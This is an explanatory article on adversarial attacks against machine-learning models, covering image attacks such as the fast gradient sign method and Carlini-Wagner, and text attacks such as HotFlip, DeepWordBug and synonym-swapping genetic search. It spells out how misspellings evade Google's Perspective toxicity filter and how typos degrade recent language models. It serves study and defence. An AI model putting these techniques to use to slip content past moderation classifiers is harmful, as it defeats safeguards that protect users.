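# Adversarial attacks on text, speech and reinforcement learning, 2017–2018, and the limits of the image-based definition

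## Adversarial examples in images: definition, norms and attack methods

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong where a person would not. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, an image classifier, a program that has learned from labelled pictures to name what a picture shows, correctly labels a photograph "panda". After an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise, the classifier labels it "gibbon", although a person still sees the same panda. Spammers had used similar methods to get past mail filters for years before the current wave of research began in 2013. That year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the best image classifiers of the day had this weakness, and they called the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

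In 2017 and 2018, researchers extended work on adversarial examples to programs that classify text, answer questions about a passage, transcribe speech and play video games. They used a definition developed for images, and parts of it fitted the new settings badly. These problems are hard to follow without the exact definition.

### Smallest change or largest error

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list x of 784 brightness values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour picture has three values per pixel. The perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first entry by entry. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier f output a label t of the attacker's choosing:

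minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1

The last condition keeps the result a displayable picture. Because the condition f(x + δ) = t is awkward to search over, Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for label t. The loss, which training reduces, is small when the network gives the label a high probability. With this method they got AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1.

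The other common form fixes a budget ε in advance and looks for the worst error within it, where y is the correct label and L the loss:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The images that satisfy this limit make up the norm ball around x. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) set out both forms in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*. The minimising form gives the distance from each image to the nearest mistake. The bounded form gives an error rate at an agreed limit, which makes it easier to compare models, and it became the standard. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all used the bounded form.

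An attack is targeted if it seeks one chosen output, as in the ostrich experiment, and untargeted if any wrong output will do.

The double bars stand for a norm, a formula that turns a whole list of changes into a single size. Four are in use:

| Norm | Formula | What it measures | Size of δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | count of entries with δᵢ ≠ 0 | how many entries changed | 2 |
| L1 | abs(δ₁) + … + abs(δₙ) | the summed size of the changes | 0.7 |
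| L2 | √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) | Euclidean length | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | largest of abs(δ₁), …, abs(δₙ) | the largest single change | 0.4 |

The choice of norm matters because an L0 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels completely, while an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly.

### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that tiny changes to each pixel matter because adversarial examples sit in small regions of the input space, too improbable to turn up in ordinary testing. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation, which starts from a linear model.

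A linear model multiplies each entry of the input by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w·x. After the attack the score is w·x + w·δ. If no entry may change by more than ε, each term wᵢδᵢ can add at most ε times the absolute size of wᵢ, and it reaches that maximum when δᵢ equals ε with the same sign as wᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε · sign(w)

and it raises the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n the number of entries. The L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε however large the image is. The shift in the score grows with n.

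For example, a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 entries. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Each entry can then move the score by about 0.00004 on average, and all of them together can move it by 10.5. Suppose also that the model turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function and that the original image scores 5, which gives the correct class a probability of 99.3%. An attacker who changes every entry in the direction that lowers the score brings it down to −5.5 and the probability to 0.4%. Noise of the same size with random signs mostly cancels out and shifts the score by about 0.02. On a 784-pixel image with weights of the same size, even the perfectly aligned perturbation would shift the score by only 0.03.

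A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close to linear around any given input, partly because designers prefer components that are easy to train. Near x, the loss J at x + δ is roughly J(x) + δ·∇ₓJ. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises, so it takes the place of w in the derivation above:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This formula, in which θ stands for the network's parameters, defines the fast gradient sign method. The method needs one gradient computation, while training performs millions of the same kind. For a targeted attack, one subtracts the sign of the gradient of the loss for the target label. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 and raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%. For the panda photograph,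 ε was 0.007, about the smallest change that the image file could record.

The linear account explains a lot, including why random noise is so much weaker than a chosen perturbation. In the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations of around 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. But the account is incomplete. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found damaging perturbations that point partly against the gradient, which a purely linear model would rule out. They favoured a multi-step version called projected gradient descent, which takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, moves the result back inside the norm ball if it has left it, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

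### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the minimising form with a much stronger search. Their attack minimises ‖δ‖ + c·g(x + δ), where g is the highest raw score among the other classes minus the target class's score, with a floor at zero. So g is zero exactly when the target's score is at least as high as every other, and lowering the floor below zero forces a more confident mistake. To keep pixels in range, the attack writes each altered pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any v, and searches over v. It chooses the constant c by repeatedly halving an interval to find the smallest value that still produces the target label, since a large c gives too little weight to keeping the change small. Finally, it rounds the pixels to the 256 levels that an image file allows and repairs any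 damage from rounding. L0 and L-infinity do not suit gradient search directly, so for those norms Carlini and Wagner ran modified loops, e.g. freezing the least useful pixels one after another. The attack succeeded on every image they tried against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Against Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel was enough to produce any label they wanted.

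### Attackers without access, and training against attacks

All of these methods need the gradient, and hence the model's parameters, so researchers call them white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, or work on a substitute model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still uses both terms in its current taxonomy and calls attacks with partial knowledge of the model gray-box.

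Attacks built on a substitute model work because of transfer, meaning that an adversarial example built against one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two separate halves of MNIST and magnified the perturbations made for one network to a standard deviation of 0.1. The magnified perturbations caused error rates of 98% in a network with a different architecture trained on the same half and 43% in a network trained on the other half. Random noise of the same size caused under 3%. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used transfer to attack commercial services. They trained substitutes for Amazon's and Google's classifiers using 800 queries to each. Adversarial examples built against the substitutes caused error rates of 96.19% in Amazon's classifier and 88.94% in Google's. Assuming white-box access therefore gives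 an attacker less of an advantage than it seems to.

The most durable defence has been adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on freshly attacked ones, and the error rate under the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped. Mądry and colleagues generalised adversarial training as a game in which an inner player picks the allowed perturbation with the highest loss and an outer player picks the model parameters that minimise that loss. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their models kept 89% accuracy on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to norm-bounded perturbations as a "toy" problem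 that remains largely unsolved.

### Why nobody had to check the label

Neither form of the definition mentions human judgment. To score an attack, a computer compares the model's output on x + δ with the label of the original x, which takes minutes for thousands of images. This is legitimate only if the altered image is valid, meaning that a person would still give the answer the scoring assumes, here the original label. The limit on the norm is used in place of that person's judgment. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) states this assumption formally: whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the true label of x + δ equals the true label of x.

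For very small ε, the premise is nearly self-evident. An 8-bit image file discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, and Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should ignore differences the format cannot record. A change that small is imperceptible, meaning that a person looking at the altered picture does not notice it, so it can hardly turn a picture of a panda into a picture of something else. For the larger budgets used on MNIST, the argument was instead that the digits are essentially black on white, or the reverse, so people can still read them when every pixel is off by 0.25.

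Tramèr and colleagues found a limit to that second argument. They took a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no L-infinity change of up to 0.4 would alter its correct answer. Then they edited digits by hand, within that limit, until they looked like other digits. Human labellers changed their answer on 88% of these images. The classifier kept its original answers, as guaranteed, and agreed with the labellers on 12%. It therefore counted as robust under the norm-based definition while being wrong, by human judgment, on most of the edited images. A better distance formula is unlikely to make the premise hold in general. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always ranked images with the same true label as closer than images with a different one would already solve the classification task, because one could label any image by looking up its nearest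 labelled example.

A change can also be large in any of these norms and still be hard to see, as when a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel. Gilmer and colleagues also questioned whether attackers care if their changes are noticed. They searched for a real system in which an attacker's input would have to be indistinguishable from an original, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or add a visible border, because the viewers want to see the fight and only need it to be watchable. Still, the premise that changes within a small norm budget are imperceptible holds well enough for photographs, and it gave researchers a number to compare.

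### Text, sound and streams of frames

The image definition also rests on assumptions that are easy to overlook when the inputs are images. It assumes that inputs are continuous, so an attacker can change every entry slightly and follow a gradient. It also assumes that the model takes one input and gives one output, with no further steps, and that people don't notice the attacker's change. Any wrong class counts as a success, however close it is to the right one.

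A model receives a sentence as discrete tokens (words, parts of words or characters). In the simplest encoding, each token is a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. Adding 0.007 to each entry gives a list that corresponds to no token. The smallest valid change replaces one token with another, which moves the 1 to a new position. This change always has an L0 size of 2, an L2 size of √2 and an L-infinity size of 1, so replacing "good" with "great" is as large a change as replacing it with "terrible".

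Sound is closer to an image than text is. A speech recogniser takes in a waveform, which is a list of air-pressure readings, typically 16,000 per second, and an attacker can shift each reading by a tiny amount. Unlike an image classifier, the recogniser outputs a whole sentence, so the attacker needs a loss that scores an entire transcription.

A game-playing agent sees a stream of images, and its policy, the function that turns what it observes into an action, runs at every time step. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) used norm-limited perturbations to attack agents that play Atari games. Each agent's network received the last four frames together, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey values. This input is a list of 28,224 numbers, so all four norms apply to it. But no frame has a correct label. There is only a game score that builds up over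 time, and each action changes the frames the agent sees next.

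## Changing characters to fool text classifiers

An attacker can compute the gradient of a neural text classifier, but a small step along it turns a character's one-hot vector into a vector that doesn't represent any character, so the attacker can't type the result.

### Adding noise to embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, moved the perturbation to a part of the model where small steps are possible. Most text models begin by looking up each word's embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that the model has learned for that word. These numbers are continuous. Let s be the embeddings of a whole text joined end to end, and g the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to s. The perturbation is

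r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂

which is a step of L2 length ε in the direction that lowers that probability fastest. Miyato and colleagues trained their classifier on s and on s + r together. They also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance, because otherwise the model could have learned enormous embeddings and made the perturbation negligible. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the error rate was 7.39% without the method and 5.91% with a variant that also learns from unlabelled reviews, about as good as any classifier at the time.

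But s + r does not correspond to a real sentence. Miyato and colleagues acknowledged this and offered the method only to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to stop attackers. One could round each perturbed embedding to the nearest real word, but Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) objected in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that words with nearby embeddings may be unrelated in meaning. They can even be opposites. In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good".

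### HotFlip: ranking real edits by gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, kept the gradient but used it only to rank edits that a person could actually type. The basic edit is a flip, which replaces character a with character b at one position. As a vector, a flip has −1 in the place for a, +1 in the place for b, and 0 everywhere else in the text. Adding it to the input gives exactly the encoding of the altered text, so nothing needs rounding. The linear approximation behind the fast gradient sign method, in which the loss changes by about δ·∇J, then reduces to one subtraction:

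estimated rise in loss = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

Both derivatives are taken at the position of the flip. One forward pass (running the classifier) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give the derivatives for every character at every position, and the attacker can use them to score all possible flips.

One of the published examples is a news item about the South African township of Soweto, which marks its birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier labelled it "World" with 57% confidence. Suppose the backward pass gave the following derivatives for the word "mood" (the numbers are invented):

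| Flip | Derivative for new character | Derivative for old character | Estimated rise in loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th letter, d → n | 1.1 | −0.3 | 1.4 | moon |
| 4th letter, d → P | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 | mooP |
| 1st letter, m → w | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | wood |
| 2nd letter, o → x | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | mxod |

HotFlip rejects any flip that produces another word in the vocabulary, because such a flip is more likely to change the meaning. This rules out "moon" and "wood" and leaves "mooP" as the highest-ranked option. In the real experiment, HotFlip also chose "mooP", and the classifier labelled the item "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

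HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as sequences of character flips. To turn "you" into "yoTu", it changes the third character from u to T and the empty fourth position to u. A deletion similarly shifts the later characters to the left. The estimated increase in loss is the sum of the estimates for each flip. The vector representing N flips has 2N nonzero entries, each 1 or −1, so its L2 length is √(2N). HotFlip divides the estimated increase by this length to compare edits of different sizes fairly.

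HotFlip uses beam search to combine several edits. At each step it keeps the b most promising sequences of edits, applies them, recomputes the gradient on each altered text and extends each sequence by one edit. A sequence's score is the sum of the estimates for its edits, each computed on the text as it stood at that step. With a budget of r edits, this takes O(br) forward passes and O(br) backward passes. Running the classifier on every possible flip would take O(brL|V|) forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 100, a beam of 10 and a budget of 20 flips, HotFlip needs about 200 passes of each kind, while trying every flip needs about four million forward passes.

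HotFlip's gradient estimate saves computation, but it can be inaccurate because it is linear and replacing one letter with another is a large change. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) built a slower version that uses the gradient to shortlist flips and then runs the classifier on many of them. It needed an average of 3.2 flips to fool their toxic-comment classifier, compared with 4.5 for ordinary HotFlip with a beam size of 10.

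Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a collection of news items in four categories, against a network that builds each word's representation from its characters. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the network give a wrong label with at least 0.9 confidence for more than 90% of the items. When the wrong label needed only 0.5 confidence, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. They also asked crowd workers to label 600 items, half of them altered so that the classifier got them wrong. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

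One wrong letter can matter a lot because the network computes a representation for any string of letters, and the representation of a misspelling can be closer to that of another word than to that of the original. When "local" was changed to "loral", the nearest neighbours were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the closest five.

Training on HotFlip's own examples cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and error on clean text from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training with noise on the embeddings, in the style of Miyato and colleagues, cut the success rate only to 87.43%. The attack still succeeded often partly because Ebrahimi and colleagues, to keep training fast, applied all the top-ranked flips at once after a single backward pass, while the attacker at test time used the full beam search. HotFlip also works on whole words, but very few word changes preserved the meaning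 of the text. Later attacks on language models ranked token changes by gradient in much the same way.

### Attacks that only send queries

Months before HotFlip, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, showed that an attacker could fool a text classifier with edits made by hand. Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity, and anyone could test a phrase on its demonstration website. Hosseini and colleagues took nine sample phrases from the site, with scores between 79% and 91%, and made small edits to the insulting words. Writing "st.upid" for "stupid" lowered one score from 86% to 2%. Doubling a letter, swapping two letters or putting spaces between all the letters also worked, and every phrase ended at 20% or below. An edit that worked in one phrase tended to work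 in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of useful misspellings. Random misspellings of the same words were less effective, so the attacker had to search for ones that worked well.

Gao and colleagues automated the search with an attack they named DeepWordBug. It first finds the words that matter most to the prediction. Let F be the classifier's score for its predicted class. For a text of n words, the attack can score word i in four ways:

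- **Replace-1:** F of the full text minus F with word i replaced by the "unknown" token.
- **Temporal head:** F of words 1 to i minus F of words 1 to i − 1.
- **Temporal tail:** F of words i to n minus F of words i + 1 to n.
- **Combined:** the head score plus a constant times the tail score.

In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", for example, the tail score of "favorite" is the score of "favorite restaurant" minus the score of "restaurant". DeepWordBug then goes down the ranking and misspells each word by swapping two neighbouring letters ("Comptuer"), substituting one ("Computnr"), deleting one ("Compter") or inserting one ("Comnputer"). It stops when it reaches a set limit on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A swap therefore counts as two edits, and each of the other changes counts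 as one.

With a budget of 30, the best scoring method reduced the accuracy of a word-level model (Word-LSTM) by an average of 68%, relative to its original accuracy, across eight datasets. For a character-level model (Char-CNN), the average reduction was 48%. Misspelling randomly chosen words reduced accuracy by only about 7% and 11%, respectively. The word-level model was so vulnerable because it replaced any misspelling outside its fixed dictionary with the same "unknown" token. In a set of e-mails from the energy company Enron, 70% of these tokens were in spam, so DeepWordBug was better at making legitimate mail look like spam than at making spam look legitimate, which limits its use to spammers.

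Some caution is needed with the 68%, because a budget of 30 lets the attacker misspell 30 of the roughly 41 words in an average AG's News item. In the Enron e-mails, which average 190 words, the same budget covers only 16% of the words. Gao and colleagues believed that most readers would understand the altered text, but unlike Ebrahimi and colleagues they did not test this on people. One of their examples contains "texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage", originally "texas gas system to the carthage".

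Spell-checking is the obvious defence, and it partly worked. On AG's News, an automatic corrector raised accuracy from 12.28% to 74.85% after single substitutions, compared with 88.45% on clean text. When the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word, the corrector raised accuracy to only 33.67%.

HotFlip attacks can also transfer to a black-box classifier. Gil and colleagues trained a network to imitate HotFlip's attacks on their own toxicity classifier, then used the network's edits on Perspective. The edits changed the label from "toxic" to "uncertain" or "non-toxic" for 42% of 136 comments, with an average of five flips per comment. Human annotators judged 87.6% of the attacked comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of the originals. Google updated Perspective's model in 2022, but Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, found serious gaps in it. *Not-in-Perspective*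 (2026) reports no significant improvement since the work of Hosseini and colleagues.

### Typos without an attacker

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, added ordinary errors to transcripts of TED talks, without searching for changes that would fool a model, and had three systems translate them into English. In the first condition, they swapped two inner letters in every word of four letters or more. In the second, they replaced one letter per word with a neighbour on the keyboard. In the third, they used real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays wherever they had one recorded for a word, which was about 40% of the German words. The BLEU scores below measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

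| German to English | Clean | Letter swaps | Keyboard typos | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

Google Translate fell from 38.7 to 18.6 on the German text with real mistakes, and Google's own spell-checker brought it back only to 25.0.

Training on noisy text helped against the same kind of noise but hardly at all against other kinds. A French system that Belinkov and Bisk trained on fully scrambled words scored 39.73 on scrambled text and 3.11 on keyboard typos. Training on a mixture of scrambling, keyboard typos and real mistakes gave the best average. Real mistakes were the hardest to imitate because many follow the sound of a word, and models trained only on artificial noise did badly on them. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise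 in Machine Translation* (2019) reported more encouraging results. Its system, trained on a different mix of artificial errors, regained between 20% and 50% of the BLEU lost to real mistakes.

These errors show that a model can fail on misspelled text even when nobody chose the misspellings. However, they were far denser than errors in normal writing, and they do not show the most damage that a few character changes can do, which is what Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to measure.

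### Readable instead of imperceptible

Changing "stupid" to "st.upid" is a failed attack by the standard used for photographs, because readers can see the dot. Gao and colleagues argued that it should count anyway, because the altered text means the same to a reader and the classifier should therefore give the same answer. This seems right for someone posting an insult, who wants the target to understand it and loses nothing if the target notices the odd spelling.

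People can read altered text because they do not depend on every letter. Belinkov and Bisk cite experiments in which scrambled letters slowed reading by only 11% and swapped letters often went unnoticed. A German speaker they asked had no trouble translating a thoroughly scrambled sentence. Whether people notice an edit also depends on how they read. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, found that annotators comparing long articles often missed DeepWordBug's edits, but located 96% of them once they knew of an attack and read carefully.

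Character-level attacks replace imperceptibility with readability, and the norm with a budget of character edits. However, the number of edits tracks readability less closely than the norm tracks imperceptibility. One edit can turn "form" into "from", a different word, which is why HotFlip needs its vocabulary check. Conversely, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted an invisible control character after every visible one, which makes the edit distance as large as the length of the text, yet a person reading it on a screen sees no change.

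### Character noise in current language models

Most language models now split text into subwords. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A common word becomes one token, while a misspelling of it usually breaks into several rarer ones. A misspelled word is therefore no longer replaced by an "unknown" token, but its encoding still changes a lot. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), Tao, Friedland and Kong found that random character noise changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping whole words at the same rate.

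Splitting words into pieces lowers accuracy only slightly on its own, at least in larger models. When Zhuo and colleagues gave models school maths problems from GSM8K with every character as a separate token, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0%. Invisible characters had a larger effect. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 94.4% of the unaltered problems, 88.5% with one invisible character after each visible one, and 70.6% with three. The smaller Qwen3-30B (A3B), which activates only about 3 billion parameters at a time, fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character and to 2.2% with three.

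Wrong letters can lower a language model's accuracy much more than filler words do. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in 10% of the words. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard typos and to 56.9% with swapped letters, but only to 84.0% with fillers such as "um". Keyboard typos also lowered the average accuracy of GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, from 90.8% to 81.5% over four benchmarks. In reasoning mode, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

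Some of the loss on GSM8K is an artefact of the scoring. When a letter swap changed a numeral, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it didn't. If a swap turns 48 into 84, a careful person would also get a different answer, which the benchmark would count as wrong. But numerals can't explain all the errors, because Qwen3.5-9B's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, also fell from 89.2% to 72.5% under keyboard typos.

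Correcting altered text is still unreliable. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard typos on yes/no questions about a passage, but it reduced accuracy further when the errors were letter swaps. When the model itself rewrote the prompt before answering, accuracy on the same questions fell from 73% to 13%, because it also changed parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

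Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models were consistently more robust within each family they tested, but *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness to typos on multiple-choice exams. The task seems to matter at least as much as size. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that a 10% typo rate barely affected Qwen models when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, while their performance on maths problems fell much more. This is encouraging for classification, the task that the attacks of 2017 and 2018 targeted, but only for random typos. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), DeepWordBug still changed 25% of the predictions of a classifier built on ModernBERT, a recent text encoder, though the classifier was only about 65% accurate before the attack. DeepWordBug also cut GPT-4o's performance by about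 10%.

Another option is to drop subwords and give the model raw bytes. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) trained a subword model and a byte-level version of it on noisy text, including text with spaces between its characters, a trick Hosseini and colleagues had used against Perspective. On spaced text, the subword model stayed at 46.59% accuracy after ten passes through the data, while the byte-level model improved from 48.78% to 56.07%. Finer input does not protect a model against chosen edits, since HotFlip was first used against a character-level model. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that byte-level models still consistently fall short of subword models in training efficiency and in performance on later tasks.

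## Replacing words and paraphrasing sentences

A reader can usually recover the original word from a misspelling. Replacing the word with a different, correctly spelled one evades a spell-checker but may change the meaning of the text. An attacker who replaces whole words therefore needs a way to tell which replacements preserve the meaning.

### Counting changed words

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a recurrent network they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward. They calculated how the output would respond to a change in each number of each word's embedding, and kept only the signs, as the fast gradient sign method does. Because no real word had exactly the embedding they wanted, they searched the network's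 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose embedding differed from the old one in the directions closest to those signs. They replaced the old word with it, and repeated this with other words until the label changed.

The attack changed an average of 9.18 words per review, in reviews that averaged 71.06 words, and the network mislabeled every one. These 2,000 reviews were the network's training data, and it had classified all of them correctly before the attack. On new reviews, its accuracy was only 78.21% before any attack.

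The budget here is the number of changed words, which is the L0 norm with words in place of pixels. In one example, the attack replaced the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent". The result is ungrammatical, but a reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film. The meaning survived partly by luck, because the search covered the whole dictionary. It could also have replaced "terrible" with "excellent", and then the network's changed answer would have been correct. Papernot and colleagues left preserving grammar and meaning to future work.

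*Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) paid much more attention to readers. One target was a character-level network that sorted short encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, such as Company, Building and Film. The researchers used gradients to find the phrases that contributed most to each class across the training texts. For Building, these included "historic" and "church". The same calculation on a single entry found the phrases that contributed most to its current label, which showed where to make changes. An attacker without gradients could blank out one word at a time and measure the drop in confidence. This method found about 80% of the class phrases that the gradients had identified.

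Liang and colleagues then combined three kinds of edit:

- **Insertion:** Adding "historic" before "principal stock exchange of Uganda" changed an entry's label from Company, at 99.7% confidence, to Building, at 88.6%.
- **Modification:** Changing "film" to the common misspelling "flim" changed another label from Film to Company, at 99.0%.
- **Removal:** Deleting "British" from the description of a television series lowered the confidence in Film from 95.5% to 60.5%, which was not enough to change the label.

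When inserting one word was not enough, the attack added a sentence containing several. After an entry about a light aircraft was given the made-up claim that the aircraft had appeared in an American romantic movie, the network labelled the entry Film with 90.2% confidence. A person would still file it under Means of Transportation, so the altered text is valid as an adversarial example, even though it now contains a falsehood. Keeping the label a person would give is a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning, but it is enough for an attacker such as a spammer.

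To test whether people noticed the changes, 23 students classified 20 texts each, half of them altered. Their accuracy was 94.8% on the altered texts and 94.2% on the others. They also marked 240 places that looked tampered with, but only 12 of these matched any of the 594 real changes. The changes were therefore close to imperceptible, even though all of them were visible in the text. Each adversarial example took about 15 minutes to make and needed some work by hand.

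### A genetic algorithm for synonyms

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, automated the search for replacements that keep the meaning. Their black-box attack uses the classifier's confidence for each label and searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of complete altered versions of the text, combines the better ones and adds random changes.

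The basic step replaces one word:

1. Pick a word at random, skipping articles and prepositions. Words with more close neighbours have a higher chance.
2. List the word's eight nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, and discard any at a Euclidean distance of more than 0.5. The table holds GloVe vectors, which place words from similar contexts close together, opposites included, so the attack first applies counter-fitting, a correction that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart.
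3. Try each remaining word in the sentence, score the results with a language model, and keep the four words that fit best.
4. Of these four, insert the one that gives the target label the highest confidence.

The attack applies this step 60 times to the original text to produce a first generation of 60 candidates with one replacement each. It then measures the classifier's confidence in the target label for each candidate. If the best candidate already gets that label, the attack stops. Otherwise, the best candidate passes unchanged into the next generation, and 59 children fill the other places. For each child, the attack draws two parents, with probabilities proportional to their confidence scores, and performs a crossover, taking the word at each position from either parent with equal probability. If one parent has "youngsters" for "kids" and the other has "horrific" for "terrible", a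 child has a one-in-four chance of getting both replacements. Finally, the basic step replaces one more word in each child.

The attack fails if it finds no adversarial example within 20 generations or has to change more than 20% of the words for film reviews, or 25% for sentence pairs. Alzantot and colleagues noted that a higher limit on changed words would raise the success rate and lower the quality of the texts.

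They tested the attack on two classifiers. One labelled IMDB film reviews, cut to 100 words, as positive or negative. The other judged whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) in pairs from the SNLI dataset follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. This task is called textual entailment. The attack could change only the hypothesis.

| | Success rate | Words changed on average |
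|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic attack | 97% | 14.7% |
| IMDB, basic step alone, applied greedily | 52% | 19% |
| SNLI, genetic attack | 70% | 23% |

The genetic search helped, since the same replacement step without a population succeeded about half as often and changed more words. SNLI was harder to attack because a hypothesis has only nine words on average, so a limit of 25% allows two replacements. Sometimes one was enough, as when replacing "runner" with "racer" in "A runner wants to head for the finish line" changed the classifier's output from entailment to contradiction.

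In one of the published reviews, the attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" twice and to "horrifying" once, "considered" to "regarded", and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier's label changed from negative (78.0% confidence) to positive (59.8%). The new words are at least as damning as the old ones, so the positive label is plainly wrong. The altered phrase "regarded slightly funny" also reads a little oddly.

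Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. Alzantot and colleagues did not report how the volunteers labelled the unaltered reviews, so some of the remaining 7.7% may come from reviews that were already ambiguous. The volunteers also rated how much each altered review differed from its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, not far below the midpoint of 2.5. Alzantot and colleagues took this to mean that the perceived difference was small, but it also means that the changes were not imperceptible.

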